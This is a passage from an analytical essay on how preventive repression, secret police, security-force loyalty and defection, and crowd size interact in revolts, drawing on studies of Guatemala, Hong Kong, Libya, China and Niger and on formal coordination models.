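Like internet shutdowns, repression tends to come where the authorities already expect trouble. To account for this, Sullivan used the share of recent abuses in each municipality that human rights groups had reported, because the government feared losing American aid and changed its methods when it knew these groups were watching. By this method, repressing one act of hidden organising reduced the number of open challenges by between 0.6 and 1, while repressing one open challenge led to about four more in most versions of the calculation and seventeen more in one.

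These figures are uncertain. Reports from some months were followed by more repression and reports from others by less, with no clear pattern. Sullivan also concedes that human rights groups probably found it hardest to document abuses in the most violent places. His simpler estimates show effects in the same direction, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

Prevention also seems to need a capable state. Sullivan treats above-average literacy in a municipality as a sign that the state was well established there. In these municipalities, repressing hidden organising clearly reduced later challenges, and attacking open challenges had no clear effect. In the other municipalities, repressing hidden organising had no clear effect, while attacking open challenges provoked more of them.

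Guatemala was in the middle of a civil war, and the open challenges Sullivan counts include kidnappings and armed attacks as well as marches and strikes. Losing a weapons instructor may hurt a guerrilla band more than losing a speaker hurts a protest movement. Sullivan also finds, in *Undermining Resistance* (2016), that the police were selective, looking for signs of organising and concentrating on groups that demanded radical change.

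### Protests that never take place

Most records of repression start with a protest, so arrests that prevent one are easy to overlook. Suppose dissidents plan 100 protests a year. The police prevent 80 by arresting the organisers and violently break up 10 of the 20 that go ahead. The next year they get better at finding organisers, so they prevent 95 protests and break up 3 of the remaining 5. The police have now stopped 98 protests, up from 90, but a researcher counting violent crackdowns would see a fall from 10 to 3.

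The protests that do go ahead are also unusual. They may be the ones whose organisers were best at hiding, or the ones the ruler didn't mind. Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, argue that we can learn little from the protests we observe about how a ruler responds to dissent, because rulers and dissidents both act on what they expect the other to do. Data sets of protest campaigns have a similar problem, since they leave out campaigns that police stopped at the planning stage.

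Ritter and Conrad tested their argument using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but should not itself affect how repressive a government is. In a correction, Ritter and Conrad, now named Monroe, reported two statistical errors in the article (Ritter and Monroe 2024). The reasoning about prevention doesn't depend on the article's estimates.

One way to study protests that never happened is to compare years when a country had secret police devoted to preventing them with years when it didn't. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) does this for 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010. It counts as secret police any agency that targeted political opponents, answered directly to the ruler, kept its members and operations secret, specialised in political intelligence, and used methods such as arbitrary arrest and torture.

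Countries had less protest when they had secret police. The difference was 0.27 on an index that combines eight data sets, larger than the fall in protest in Estonia when it became independent in 1991. This estimate accounts for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them at once, such as the end of the Cold War.

The result was less certain when Choulis and colleagues looked only at changes within a single regime. New regimes often abolish the secret police they inherit, and they may face more protest for other reasons, such as weak control over the country. The study also records only whether a secret police force existed, so it can't separate the effect of arrests from that of the force's reputation.

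### Arrests that bring people out

Choulis and colleagues also cite evidence that goes against their own result. Hager and Krakowski found that communities in communist Poland were more likely to protest when they were exposed to secret police officers. Steinert and Dworschak found that political imprisonment encouraged protest in East Germany. Secret police could still reduce protest on average if fear usually outweighs anger, but apparently it did not in these two countries.

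An arrest in Libya clearly backfired. Activists had called for protests on 17 February 2011. On 15 February, security forces in Benghazi detained Fathi Terbil, a lawyer for the families of prisoners killed in a 1996 massacre. Hundreds of people gathered outside the police headquarters to demand his release. Within days the protests had spread, part of the garrison had changed sides, and the government had lost the city.

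### Hong Kong since 2019

In 2019, Hong Kong's government proposed a law that would let it send suspects to mainland China for trial. Organisers said more than a million people marched against it on 9 June, while police put the number at 240,000. Three days later, police fired tear gas and rubber bullets at a crowd outside the legislature. The government suspended the bill on 15 June, but an even larger crowd marched the next day. The protesters' demands grew to include an inquiry into the police and free elections for the city's leader.

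At the end of August, police banned a march and arrested several well-known activists, including Joshua Wong, the day before it was due to take place. Tens of thousands of people came out anyway. The movement had no central leadership, and protesters made their plans on online forums and messaging apps. Many people could do an organiser's job, so arresting a few organisers changed little.

By spring 2020, Hong Kong police had made several thousand arrests, and pandemic rules had banned gatherings of more than four people. On 30 June, Beijing imposed a National Security Law on the city, with penalties of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Thousands protested the next day, and police arrested about 370 of them, ten under the new law.

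The authorities then turned to the people who might organise the next movement. In July 2020, opposition parties had held an unofficial primary in which about 600,000 people voted. The parties hoped to win a majority in the legislature and use it to block the budget and force the city's leader to resign. On 6 January 2021, police arrested more than fifty people involved in the primary, and prosecutors later charged 47 of them with conspiracy to commit subversion. The law makes bail very hard to get, so most of the defendants spent years in custody before the verdict. In 2024, the court sentenced 45 of them to between four and ten years in prison.

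On the morning of 4 June 2021, police arrested Chow Hang-tung, an organiser of the yearly vigil for the victims of Tiananmen, and closed off the park where people had held it. The Civil Human Rights Front, which had organised the huge marches of June 2019 and the annual 1 July march that the Hong Kong students attended, disbanded that August. The city's largest teachers' union and an independent trade union federation also closed that year.

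By the end of 2025, Hong Kong still hadn't seen another march on the scale of 2019. The pandemic can't explain the absence of such marches after the city lifted its restrictions. In March 2023, police allowed about 80 people to march against a land reclamation project, on condition that they wore numbered tags and stayed inside a moving cordon. In November 2025, a fire in a housing complex killed more than 150 people. Within days, national security police detained a student who had helped start a petition for an independent inquiry.

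Arrests under the new law were only one cause. Police had already arrested more than 10,000 people over the protests of 2019 and 2020, and more than 100,000 residents later moved to Britain, probably including many who would otherwise have marched. But a small number of arrests may have had a large effect. By mid-2025, police had arrested just over 300 people on national security grounds, in a city of 7.5 million.

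### The agents and the force behind them

A ruler who relies on prevention depends on the agents who carry it out. Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, whom Choulis and colleagues quote, call preventive repression a dictator's "first line of defense". Dragu and Przeworski argued in 2019 that the ruler cannot fully control these agents. An agent may neglect his work to extort money, or use his position to gain power at the ruler's expense. In October 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a private dinner.

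Rulers can recruit people who need the job. Scharpf and Gläßel, cited by Choulis and colleagues, found that agents of Argentina's secret police tended to be unskilled and mediocre, with little chance of promotion in the regular forces. That gave them a reason to do what their superiors wanted.

Agents need little loyalty to stop a protest before it forms, which supports the coordination view. An army that confronts a million marchers may need thousands of soldiers who are willing to shoot. A few officers can arrest an organiser at his home at dawn. They face one person, who is probably unarmed, and can tell themselves that this is ordinary police work. If one officer refuses, a colleague can take his place. Such refusals would leave few traces, so it is hard to know how rare they are, but officers have much less reason to refuse an arrest than an order to fire on a crowd.

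Preventing a protest can still take a lot of people. Romania had about 450,000 informers in 1989, roughly one for every fifty inhabitants. But informers only have to report what they hear, and arrests can take far fewer people. In Hong Kong, about 1,000 officers from a force of around 30,000 were enough for the arrests of January 2021.

Hong Kong's police obeyed their orders in both 2019 and 2021. Since their loyalty hardly changed, it cannot explain why the crowds disappeared. Between those years, organisers and their organisations disappeared and the penalties for replacing them rose sharply, as we would expect if the coordination view were right.

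A supporter of the enforcer view would reply that 300 arrests can't physically stop a million people from marching. Most of the marchers of 2019 were still free in 2021 and knew how to organise without leaders. If they stayed at home because they were afraid, the arrests worked mainly as a warning, and a warning works only if people expect force to follow. Chinese paramilitary police gathered just across the border in Shenzhen in August 2019, so Hong Kongers had reason to think that Beijing would send more force if the local police failed. Sullivan notes that the Guatemalan army often told villages where it suspected there were insurgents to form a civil defence unit under military supervision or be killed.

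Arresting an organiser can fail to prevent a revolt when that force collapses, as it did in Benghazi. The police there detained an organiser two days before a planned protest, much as the Chinese police do before sensitive dates, but the crowd that came to demand his release soon faced a garrison that was falling apart. If Hong Kongers had expected their police to fall apart too, they might well have filled the streets after the arrests of 2021.

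In Hong Kong, prevention worked by reducing turnout, without any change in the enforcers' loyalty. It probably also depended on people believing that the police would keep obeying orders. A ruler who doubts his own soldiers can exploit such a belief even when it is false, as long as he arrests organisers early enough that the soldiers never have to confront a protest.

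## When soldiers and police refuse

Hong Kong's police kept obeying orders, so we cannot learn from that case what a crowd achieves once enforcers stop. Writers who hold the enforcer view think that whether enforcers obey decides most revolts. They argue that a disciplined force willing to shoot can defeat any unarmed crowd, and that a ruler who commands such a force will use it before he gives up power, so a revolt can win only if discipline fails.

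### An army against an unarmed crowd

Friedrich Engels, quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, warned would-be insurgents that their opponents had "all the advantage of organization, discipline and habitual authority". *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) cites a mercenary who served under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons in Libya in 2011. He said that his unit would kill three or four people at the front of a crowd and the rest would run away.

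A crowd of 10,000 could overrun 50 riflemen if everyone charged at once. But the people in front would probably die, so each person would rather let somebody else go first. Soldiers face the same problem, but armies have drill, officers and courts martial to deal with it, so part of their advantage over a crowd is better coordination.

Chorley's *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943) argued that insurgents cannot win permanently against a professional army that uses its full strength. They win when the army has already been crippled by something else, often a long and unsuccessful war. Her cases include the American and French Revolutions, Garibaldi's campaigns in Italy and the Irish War of Independence. In Ireland, British troops stayed loyal but did not use their full strength, because opinion in Britain limited what the government could order them to do.

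Russell studied fourteen rebellions and scored the armies on how disloyal they were, how early the disloyalty began and how much of the force it involved. She found more disloyalty where the rebels won. Timing matters because soldiers also desert an army that is already losing, and then their disloyalty results from the rebels' success.

Skocpol, writing about France, Russia and China, argued that a state can lose nearly all its legitimacy and still survive mass revolts if its coercive organisations hold together. In 1905, strikes, peasant risings and some mutinies shook the Russian empire, but most of the army stayed loyal, and the Tsar used it to crush the revolution once the war with Japan was over. In February 1917, during a much worse war, the Petrograd garrison mutinied within days. The army's loyalty wasn't the only difference between the two revolts, since the second war also made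 civilians hungrier and angrier.

Most of these cases involve armed rebels, who test an army's strength as well as its obedience. The argument should hold even better for unarmed protesters, at least in a street or a square, but it is weaker for strikes. Troops can clear a refinery, but they usually can't run it, and a ruler without fuel or revenue may fall even if his whole army obeys.

### Kinds of refusal

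Soldiers can refuse in several ways, and those who want no part in a massacre often choose the least visible. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) compares the forms refusal took in nonviolent and violent campaigns.

| Kind of refusal | What soldiers or police do | More likely during |
|---|---|---|
| Shirking | Stand idle, arrive late or aim to miss | Nonviolent campaigns |
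| Public criticism | Speak against the regime or for its opponents | Nonviolent campaigns |
| Desertion | Leave the force and keep away from the conflict | Violent campaigns |
| Withdrawal of support | Stay together as a force but stop defending the ruler | Nonviolent campaigns |
| Changing sides | Join the opposition, often with their weapons | Violent campaigns |

Dahl and colleagues explain the pattern by how hard or dangerous each kind of campaign makes it for soldiers to repress, fight or leave. A soldier facing an unarmed crowd is in little danger if he does nothing, so he may be able to avoid shooting anyone simply by shirking. If the other side is shooting at him, doing nothing could get him killed, so he has more reason to leave, and an armed opposition has units he can join.

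Nonviolent campaigns were also more likely to cause large-scale shifts in loyalty. But counting only soldiers who changed sides would miss most of the refusal that nonviolent campaigns produce, which may be one reason earlier studies disagreed. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a data set covering both kinds of campaign. Even careful coders will find shirking hard to record, because it works best when it looks like a delay in traffic or a misunderstood order.

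Military leaders avoid ordering deployments that might divide their soldiers, according to research cited in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020). If a general keeps his men in barracks because he expects them to disobey, there is no refusal to record, but the ruler is just as undefended as if they had refused.

Mutiny is a different kind of disobedience, in which soldiers act together to confront their superiors, usually with demands about pay or conditions. Most mutineers want to stay in the army, and mutinies can happen without any protests. *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* reports that over a third of mutinies were violent, but only 6 per cent involved civilian deaths. Mutinies were most common in regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features.

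### What keeps soldiers loyal

Barany argues that anyone who could predict how the army will react to a revolution could make a good guess about whether the revolution will succeed. Most attempts to predict the army's reaction start from what a soldier stands to gain or lose.

Let q be a soldier's estimate of the chance that the ruler will survive. If the ruler survives, the soldier is better off by A for having obeyed, because he keeps his pay and avoids prison. If the ruler falls, he is better off by B for having refused, because the new government won't try him for shooting people and may keep him on. Leaving conscience aside for now, he obeys if

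qA > (1 − q)B, or q > B/(A + B)

Suppose A is 3 and B is 2. The soldier obeys as long as he thinks the ruler has more than a 40 per cent chance of surviving. A badly paid conscript with no career to lose might have an A of only 1 and the same B, so he obeys only if he puts that chance above 67 per cent. A member of the ruler's clan whom no new government would trust might have an A of 3 and a B of 0.5, so he obeys until he thinks the chance has fallen to about 14 per cent.

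Rulers can influence each of these quantities. Tófalvi (2013), in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change*, proposes that autocrats buy loyalty with money and privileges, and strengthen it by choosing soldiers who are distant from the rest of society. Volunteers can be more distant than conscripts, who come from the same families as the protesters and will soon return to them. Recruiting from a favoured ethnic group both increases this distance and lowers B. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under his son Qusay and filled it with fellow Sunnis, members of loyal tribes and relatives from his home region of Tikrit. Chin and colleagues point out that these men could expect little from any government that replaced him.

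A ruler can also take personal control of the whole security apparatus. Chin and colleagues measured this in dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 using five signs: whether the ruler created paramilitary forces loyal to himself, controlled the security apparatus directly, chose the top officers at his own discretion, purged officers for disloyalty, and promoted them for loyalty. A major nonviolent uprising began in only 3.8 per cent of the years they studied. A substantial but not extreme increase in personal control (one standard deviation) lowered that chance by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

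Across 181 uprisings in 81 countries, security forces under a dictator's personal control repressed uprisings more harshly than other forces did. The difference was largest in the first year and had roughly vanished by the fifth. Greater personal control also lowered the yearly chance of a transition to democracy by a little over 2 percentage points. The average chance was only about 2 per cent, so a typical dictatorship's chance could not fall by that much, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

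None of the five signs measures loyalty directly. Rulers also tend to purge rivals when the danger of a coup is low, so personal control may partly reflect security they already had. Chin and colleagues tried to account for this by examining changes within the same regime and testing dozens of other explanations, and the effect of personal control on uprisings remained.

### Rival forces and specialised forces

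Rulers who favour some soldiers annoy the others. Dahl (2016) found in *Military Defection* that security forces were more likely to defect from rulers who had used a broad set of measures against coups. This result and the findings on personalised forces seem to conflict, but both can be true if the favoured guards fight on while neglected regiments leave. According to Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II*, the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin found that armies in regimes well protected against coups can still fall apart when soldiers start a civil war.

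Rulers often guard against coups by counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed forces under separate commanders so that one can fight another. They also discourage joint training and promote relatives, which leaves soldiers resentful and poorly prepared for an uprising. Dworschak argues that dividing the forces does no such harm when the aim is specialisation. India, for example, keeps many separate forces because fighting Pakistan and fighting insurgents require different training. Soldiers who are good at handling an uprising expect the government to win, which gives them a reason to stay loyal.

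Dworschak scores each country's forces as 2√j + Σs², where j is the number of separate forces and s is each one's share of all personnel. A single army scores 2 + 1 = 3. Five forces score about 5 if the largest has 70 per cent of the personnel and the others are equal in size. Unequal sizes raise the score because a small force beside a big army can't do much to stop a coup, so it is more likely to be specialised.

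He applied this to 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1981 and 2006, counting a defection whenever part of the security forces openly joined the opposition. In a country with a very low risk of a coup, raising the score from 3 to 5 cut the estimated chance of defection in a given year from 76 to 14 per cent.

That result assumes a coup risk near the bottom of the range, where the effect is largest. At the median coup risk, his published coefficients imply that defection falls from about 42 to 16 per cent. Where the risk is very high, the estimate is that more divided forces defect more. Leaving out India, which has the highest scores in the data, makes the effect somewhat smaller and less certain. The score counts forces but does not measure how they were trained, so specialisation is inferred from a low coup risk.

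### Refusing together

A soldier's estimate of the ruler's chances, q, depends largely on what he thinks other soldiers will do. Suppose a thousand soldiers will each obey if q is above 0.4. If they all expect the others to obey, they may put q at 0.9, so they all obey and the ruler survives. If they all expect the others to refuse, they may put q at 0.1, so they all refuse and he falls. Their pay and their opinion of the ruler are the same in both cases. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* notes that joining the side one expects to win can be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

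Naunihal Singh made a similar argument about coups in *Seizing Power* (2014), drawing on interviews with participants in coup attempts in Ghana. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other. Plotters therefore try to seize the radio station early and announce that they have already won. Soldiers in every barracks hear the broadcast and know that the others have heard it too. This can lead them to expect the coup to succeed, and it then succeeds because they go along with it.

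A policeman who shirks quietly, for example by pretending that his van has broken down, protects himself, but his colleagues may believe the excuse and not realize that he is refusing orders. To encourage them to refuse too, he would have to do so openly, and then his superiors would also know.

If a ruler needs only one obedient unit to put down a revolt, the revolt can succeed only if every unit refuses. Suppose he has ten units, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The revolt is therefore unlikely to succeed unless soldiers influence each other's decisions to refuse.

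General Xu Qinxian acted largely alone when he refused to lead troops into Beijing in 1989. He commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the best units in China. On 18 May, while students occupied Tiananmen Square, his superiors summoned him from hospital and ordered him to send troops into the city to enforce martial law. After he refused, the authorities arrested him, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison.

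His army went to Beijing under other officers. On the night of 3 June it fought its way in from the west, and its soldiers shot many people around Muxidi, a few kilometres from the square. Several retired generals had also signed a letter opposing the use of troops. On the morning of 4 June, part of another army stalled at Muxidi and abandoned its vehicles, but the square was already empty.

Xu was like the first person in Kuran's society of ten, who acts regardless of what others do. But he refused in front of a few superiors, who could remove him before other commanders had to choose whether to obey. Outside that circle, it was only a rumour. The leadership had also called in troops from many parts of the country, so no single commander could stop the operation. His case doesn't show that open refusal by several commanders would have failed.

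### Niger and the Russians

A ruler who doubts his own soldiers can bring in outside troops. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani took power in a 2023 coup, ended military cooperation with France and the United States, and turned to Russia. On the night of 28 August 2026, a group of mostly young soldiers seized an air base at the airport of the capital, Niamey, took other soldiers hostage and fired near the presidential palace. According to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), many of the mutineers had been fighting jihadists, who had killed large numbers of soldiers over the previous year.

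The mutineers behaved much as Singh would have expected. allAfrica's *Nigeria* reports that they announced from the base that Tchiani was no longer head of state, and that the attack briefly disrupted state radio and television. They also tried to rally troops stationed outside the city. But they never controlled the broadcasts for long, and state television later showed captured mutineers live.

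The mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them, and the guard struggled to retake the base. It succeeded after Africa Corps, a force under Russia's defence ministry, joined the fight on the ground and from the air. *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, cites analysts who said either side could have won until then. Russia's ambassador, who had an obvious interest in doing so, also credited Africa Corps.

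One of these analysts, Nathaniel Powell, pointed out that a foreign force has no local interests competing for its loyalty. Its members' pay and careers don't depend on who governs Niger, and they are unlikely to have relatives among the mutineers. But the ruler now depends on a foreign government. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad, 2013) treats how fragile soldiers think a regime is as a major influence on whether they defect, and they judge this partly by the regime's outside support. East Germany's rulers lost that support in 1989, when Gorbachev decided not to intervene.

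The mutiny in Niger shows only that outsiders can defeat rebellious troops, since the soldiers were not refusing to fire on a crowd. Africa Corps had an estimated 200 to 300 people in the country, which was enough to tip a battle for one air base but would not be enough to hold a city of more than a million against a mass uprising. Tchiani still needs Nigerien soldiers, and he evidently doubts their loyalty. On 11 September he replaced the head of the armed forces, and Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026) reported that purges in the army were continuing.

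### Interest and conscience

Armies that refuse to defend a ruler may be acting mostly in their own interests, though many accounts of refusal emphasise soldiers' unwillingness to shoot their own people. Niger's mutineers were angry about deaths at the front and poor conditions, and Tunisia's army abandoned a president who had kept it small and short of money. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by declining to defend the ruler against an uprising. An army pursuing only its own interests may do both, and protesters who welcome its support can end up under military rule.

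This objection does little to weaken the enforcer view, under which discipline has to fail for a revolt to succeed, whatever the cause. But the cause does affect what a successful revolt leads to, and the objection gives protesters a reason not to rely on sympathy alone.

Interest doesn't explain everything, though. An essay republished by Brewminate (2026) argues that it cannot explain why men who built their careers on discipline would come to see their interests differently during an uprising. If the conscience of the soldier with an A of 3 and a B of 2 also puts a weight of 1 against shooting unarmed people, he obeys only if 3q is greater than 2(1 − q) + 1. He must then think the ruler's chance of survival, q, is above 0.6, where before it only had to be above 0.4. His conscience makes him refuse if he thinks the ruler has an even chance, but he still shoots if he is sure the ruler will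 survive.

Soldiers' own accounts are weak evidence of how often conscience matters. After a revolution, those who refused have good reason to say they did it for the people, and those who fired can say they had no choice.

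## How turnout and refusal affect each other

A soldier who will shoot only if he expects the ruler to survive has to judge the ruler's chances, and the size of the crowd is one of the few signs he can see for himself. People deciding whether to join that crowd are also guessing whether he will shoot. So in most real revolts the chances of turnout and refusal probably rise and fall together, whereas in the invented country each could change while the other stayed the same.

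### What a crowd does to soldiers

A larger crowd gives soldiers more reason to refuse to shoot. Troops may be able to scatter a few hundred people by killing two or three, but to clear a million people out of a capital they could have to kill thousands, perhaps including their own relatives. The soldier whose moral objection to shooting had a weight of 1 obeyed only if he thought the ruler's chance of survival was above 60 per cent. If the prospect of a bigger massacre raises that weight to 2, he obeys only if he thinks the chance is above 80 per cent.

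The crowd also makes the ruler look weaker. Suppose its size lowers the soldier's estimate of the ruler's chances from 90 to 70 per cent. He would still obey if only that estimate had changed, or if only his conscience had risen from 1 to 2, but he refuses because the crowd has changed both.

Crowd size may also determine how much soldiers' expectations of each other matter. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* argues that repression can become a coordination game among the ruler's agents once dissent is powerful enough. Presumably one unit can deal with a small march alone but needs other units to help with a huge one. A ruler who expects his agents to disobey is less likely to order repression, so a large enough crowd can win without any soldier refusing an order.

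A ruler can try to counter the impression that a crowd makes on soldiers. In the formal model of *Repressive agent defections* (2019), leaders use repression to hide how likely they are to lose power, so that their agents do not desert them. Shooting at a march early on would then be meant partly to keep soldiers loyal.

### What soldiers do to a crowd

If people expect soldiers to refuse orders, marching looks safer. Chin and colleagues point out that loyal forces discourage a protester in two ways. He fears for his own safety, and he thinks the protest is less likely to succeed because others will be frightened off. Doubts about the soldiers' loyalty should therefore ease both worries.

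They give the example of Belarus, where Alexander Lukashenko had far more personal control over the security forces than the rulers who fell to mass protests in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. In 2001, Belarusian activists founded a youth movement modelled on the one that had helped bring down Milošević in Serbia. But their largest protest before 2020, in March 2006, drew only about 20,000 people, and the security forces crushed it within days. This fits the idea that crowds stay small when people expect the security forces to obey orders. But loyal forces also arrest more organisers beforehand, which reduces turnout even if nobody is thinking about whether they would shoot.

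Numbers can protect protesters even when the police obey every order. In a model by Jehiel and Leduc (2026), activists join a movement at different times and the government chooses when to strike. Punishment stops deterring people once the movement is large enough, so the government can wait only until then. If activists have only a rough idea of how many others have joined, the government may wait longer to keep them uncertain. It can then wait so long that punishment no longer deters anyone.

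### Protest as news for officers

*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) models citizens considering a protest and elites considering a coup against the same leader. A protest pools what citizens know about the leader and makes it public. According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, plotters learn from the protest how well the leader could withstand a coup. They also become surer of what other elites will do, because all of them have seen the same protest. This added certainty makes plotters "overreact", responding more strongly than the information about the leader alone would justify.

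The model implies that protests help plotters more where the press is free, because citizens there are better informed and plotters can learn more about the leader from their turnout. Using data from many countries, Casper and Tyson found that mass protests made coup attempts more likely, especially where the media were freer. They suggest that Gaddafi was safe from a coup in 2011 partly because Libya had almost no independent press. But Gaddafi had also put relatives and clansmen in charge of key forces, which could explain the absence of a coup just as well.

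Johnson and Thyne add in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* that protests suggest a regime is illegitimate and make foreign governments less likely to punish coup plotters. They expect the effect to be strongest when protests are peaceful or close to the capital.

Coups, like refusals to shoot, depend on officers' guesses about what other officers will do. Crowds can also stop a coup. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* points out that informed citizens may protest to bring back a ruler whom plotters have removed, so a ruler who fears a palace coup may gain from a freer press. In Turkey in July 2016, people who took to the streets at President Erdoğan's call helped defeat soldiers trying to overthrow him.

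### Two groups that both have to coordinate

In Casper and Tyson's model, officers learn from protesters, but protesters do not react to officers. In *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, Tyson and Smith (2018) let each group take account of the other. They start from the game in which a regime falls if the share of citizens attacking it exceeds its strength, and add "adherents", people who are better off under this ruler than under another. Soldiers, police and party officials can all be adherents.

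Let R be the share of opponents who rebel, E the share of adherents who support the ruler, and λ the adherents' importance relative to the opponents. θ is now the regime's strength apart from its adherents. In a simple version of the model, the regime survives if

θ + λE > R

An opponent who rebels gains 1 if the regime falls and loses Cᵣ either way. An adherent who supports the ruler gains 1 if the regime survives and loses Cₐ either way. Nobody can see what the others are doing, and each person has only an imprecise estimate of θ.

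If people have nothing but their private estimates, a regime on the edge of falling faces a rebellion by a share 1 − Cᵣ of its opponents, as in the game without adherents. By the same reasoning, a share 1 − Cₐ of its adherents support it. The strength below which regimes fall is therefore

θ\* = 1 − Cᵣ − λ(1 − Cₐ)

Suppose Cᵣ is 0.7, Cₐ is 0.6 and λ is 0.5. Then θ\* is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If the ruler cuts his supporters' rewards so that Cₐ rises to 0.8, θ\* rises to 0.2. Regimes with strengths between 0.1 and 0.2 now fall, even though protesting is no easier than before.

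Either a regime's opponents or its adherents can fail to coordinate. With the original numbers, a regime falls if its strength is below 0.1, and at that threshold 30 per cent of opponents rebel and 40 per cent of adherents support it. If support stayed at 40 per cent, a rebellion by every opponent could bring down any regime with a strength below 0.8, so regimes between 0.1 and 0.8 survive because opponents fail to coordinate. If the rebellion stayed at 30 per cent, full support from adherents could save any regime with a strength above −0.2, so regimes between −0.2 and 0.1 fall because adherents fail to coordinate.

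Public news links the two groups' decisions more closely. A report that the treasury is empty emboldens citizens and worries soldiers, and each group knows that the other has heard it. Tyson and Smith show that both groups adjust to such news by the same amount, even if soldiers have much better private information. A ruler therefore cannot secure his soldiers' support just by telling them privately that he is strong, because they also worry about what citizens believe.

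If public news is precise enough, or adherents matter enough, the same regime can have two possible outcomes. Either opponents rebel readily and adherents desert, or opponents stay home and adherents hold firm. Better public information then makes the result harder to predict, because an analyst would also have to know which outcome people expect.

Tyson and Smith conclude that explanations based on elites and explanations based on the masses "cannot be viewed in isolation", but their argument is theoretical. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) note in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* that researchers have rarely applied such games to real data and that laboratory experiments have given the games only limited support. Their own model can be fitted to data on coups, but it treats all participants as one group, so it cannot measure how citizens and soldiers affect each other.

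### A numerical example

Tyson and Smith's players all choose at once, but a revolt usually takes days or weeks, and people react to what they saw yesterday. Suppose that p is the share of citizens in the street and s the share of enforcers who refuse orders. Each day, turnout moves to

b + 0.8p + 0.5s

but can never exceed 1. The number b is the share of citizens who would come out even if nobody else had. Each 10 percentage points of turnout today bring out 8 points tomorrow, and each 10 points of refusal add another 5. Enforcers begin to refuse when turnout passes 0.4, and from then on s = p − 0.4. The ruler falls if more than half of them refuse.

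If b is 0.05, turnout grows from nothing towards 0.25 and stays there. Nobody refuses, and the ruler survives.

If b is 0.10, turnout is 0.10 on the first day, 0.18 on the second and 0.24 on the third. The growth slows, and on the seventh day turnout is still just below 0.4. On the eighth day it reaches 0.416, and fewer than 2 per cent of the enforcers refuse. But even these few refusals bring out more people, which leads more enforcers to refuse. Turnout is 0.57 on the twelfth day and 1 on the sixteenth, when 60 per cent of the enforcers are refusing and the ruler falls.

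Below 0.4, an extra point of turnout brings 0.8 of a point the next day, so growth dies away. Above 0.4, it brings another 0.5 of a point through the enforcers, for a total of 1.3, so growth speeds up.

If b stays at 0.10 but no enforcer ever refuses, turnout stops at 0.5 and the ruler survives with half the country protesting. If enforcers are as willing to refuse as before but citizens are a little less responsive to each other, with 0.7 in place of 0.8 and b still at 0.10, turnout stops at 0.33 and no enforcer refuses because the crowd never gets big enough.

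| b | Response to others' turnout | Can enforcers refuse? | Final turnout | Final share refusing | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | Survives |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | Yes | 1 | 0.6 | Falls |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | No | 0.50 | 0 | Survives |
| 0.10 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.33 | 0 | Survives |

Either change alone saves the ruler. Someone who studied only the country with obedient enforcers would correctly credit their loyalty, and someone who studied only the one with less responsive citizens would correctly say that people failed to coordinate.

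A false rumour can also become true. In the quiet country, where b is 0.05 and turnout has settled at 0.25, if people come to believe a rumour that 60 per cent of the enforcers will refuse, turnout jumps to 0.55 the next day. Only 15 per cent actually refuse, but that is enough to keep the crowd growing, and the revolt succeeds. If the rumoured figure had been 40 per cent, turnout would have reached 0.45 and then fallen back to 0.25.

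### What would break the example

I chose these numbers to make the feedback visible, and nobody has measured them in a real revolt.

The example assumes that large crowds make enforcers more willing to refuse. Large crowds may instead make them harsher, particularly if they expect the crowd to take revenge on them or their ethnic group. Suppose that, when b is 0.10, each point of turnout above 0.4 makes enforcers harsh enough to drive away as many people as a point of refusal would have brought out. Turnout then settles at about 0.43, lower than if they had kept obeying without becoming more violent.

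It also assumes that citizens encourage each other. If many of them are free riders, as the Hong Kong students seemed to be, the response could be far below 0.8 or even negative, and the crowd might never grow large enough for soldiers to refuse orders.

Refusal may not make the streets safer, either. Even if everyone protests, 40 per cent of the enforcers in the example remain loyal, and the ruler falls only because I assumed he needs at least half of them. Chin and colleagues argue that a split between favoured and neglected units may lead to civil war. Refusal by some soldiers might then keep people at home.

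Finally, the ruler in the example does nothing. A real one could give in, make arrests or call in foreign troops. He might even allow protests when his forces are reliable. Slantchev and Matush (2019) argue in *The Authoritarian Wager* that rulers who can fully repress political action do so, but those with more moderate capacity may prefer to allow open opposition. People then learn little from a growing crowd about whether soldiers would obey an order to shoot.

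### When one constraint still binds

Even with feedback, it can still make sense to ask which constraint binds. In the quiet country, the binding constraint for small changes is on the citizens' side. Raising b from 0.05 to 0.06 raises turnout from 0.25 to 0.30. If enforcers begin to refuse at a turnout of 0.39 instead of 0.4, nothing changes, because the crowd is still too small to reach that level.

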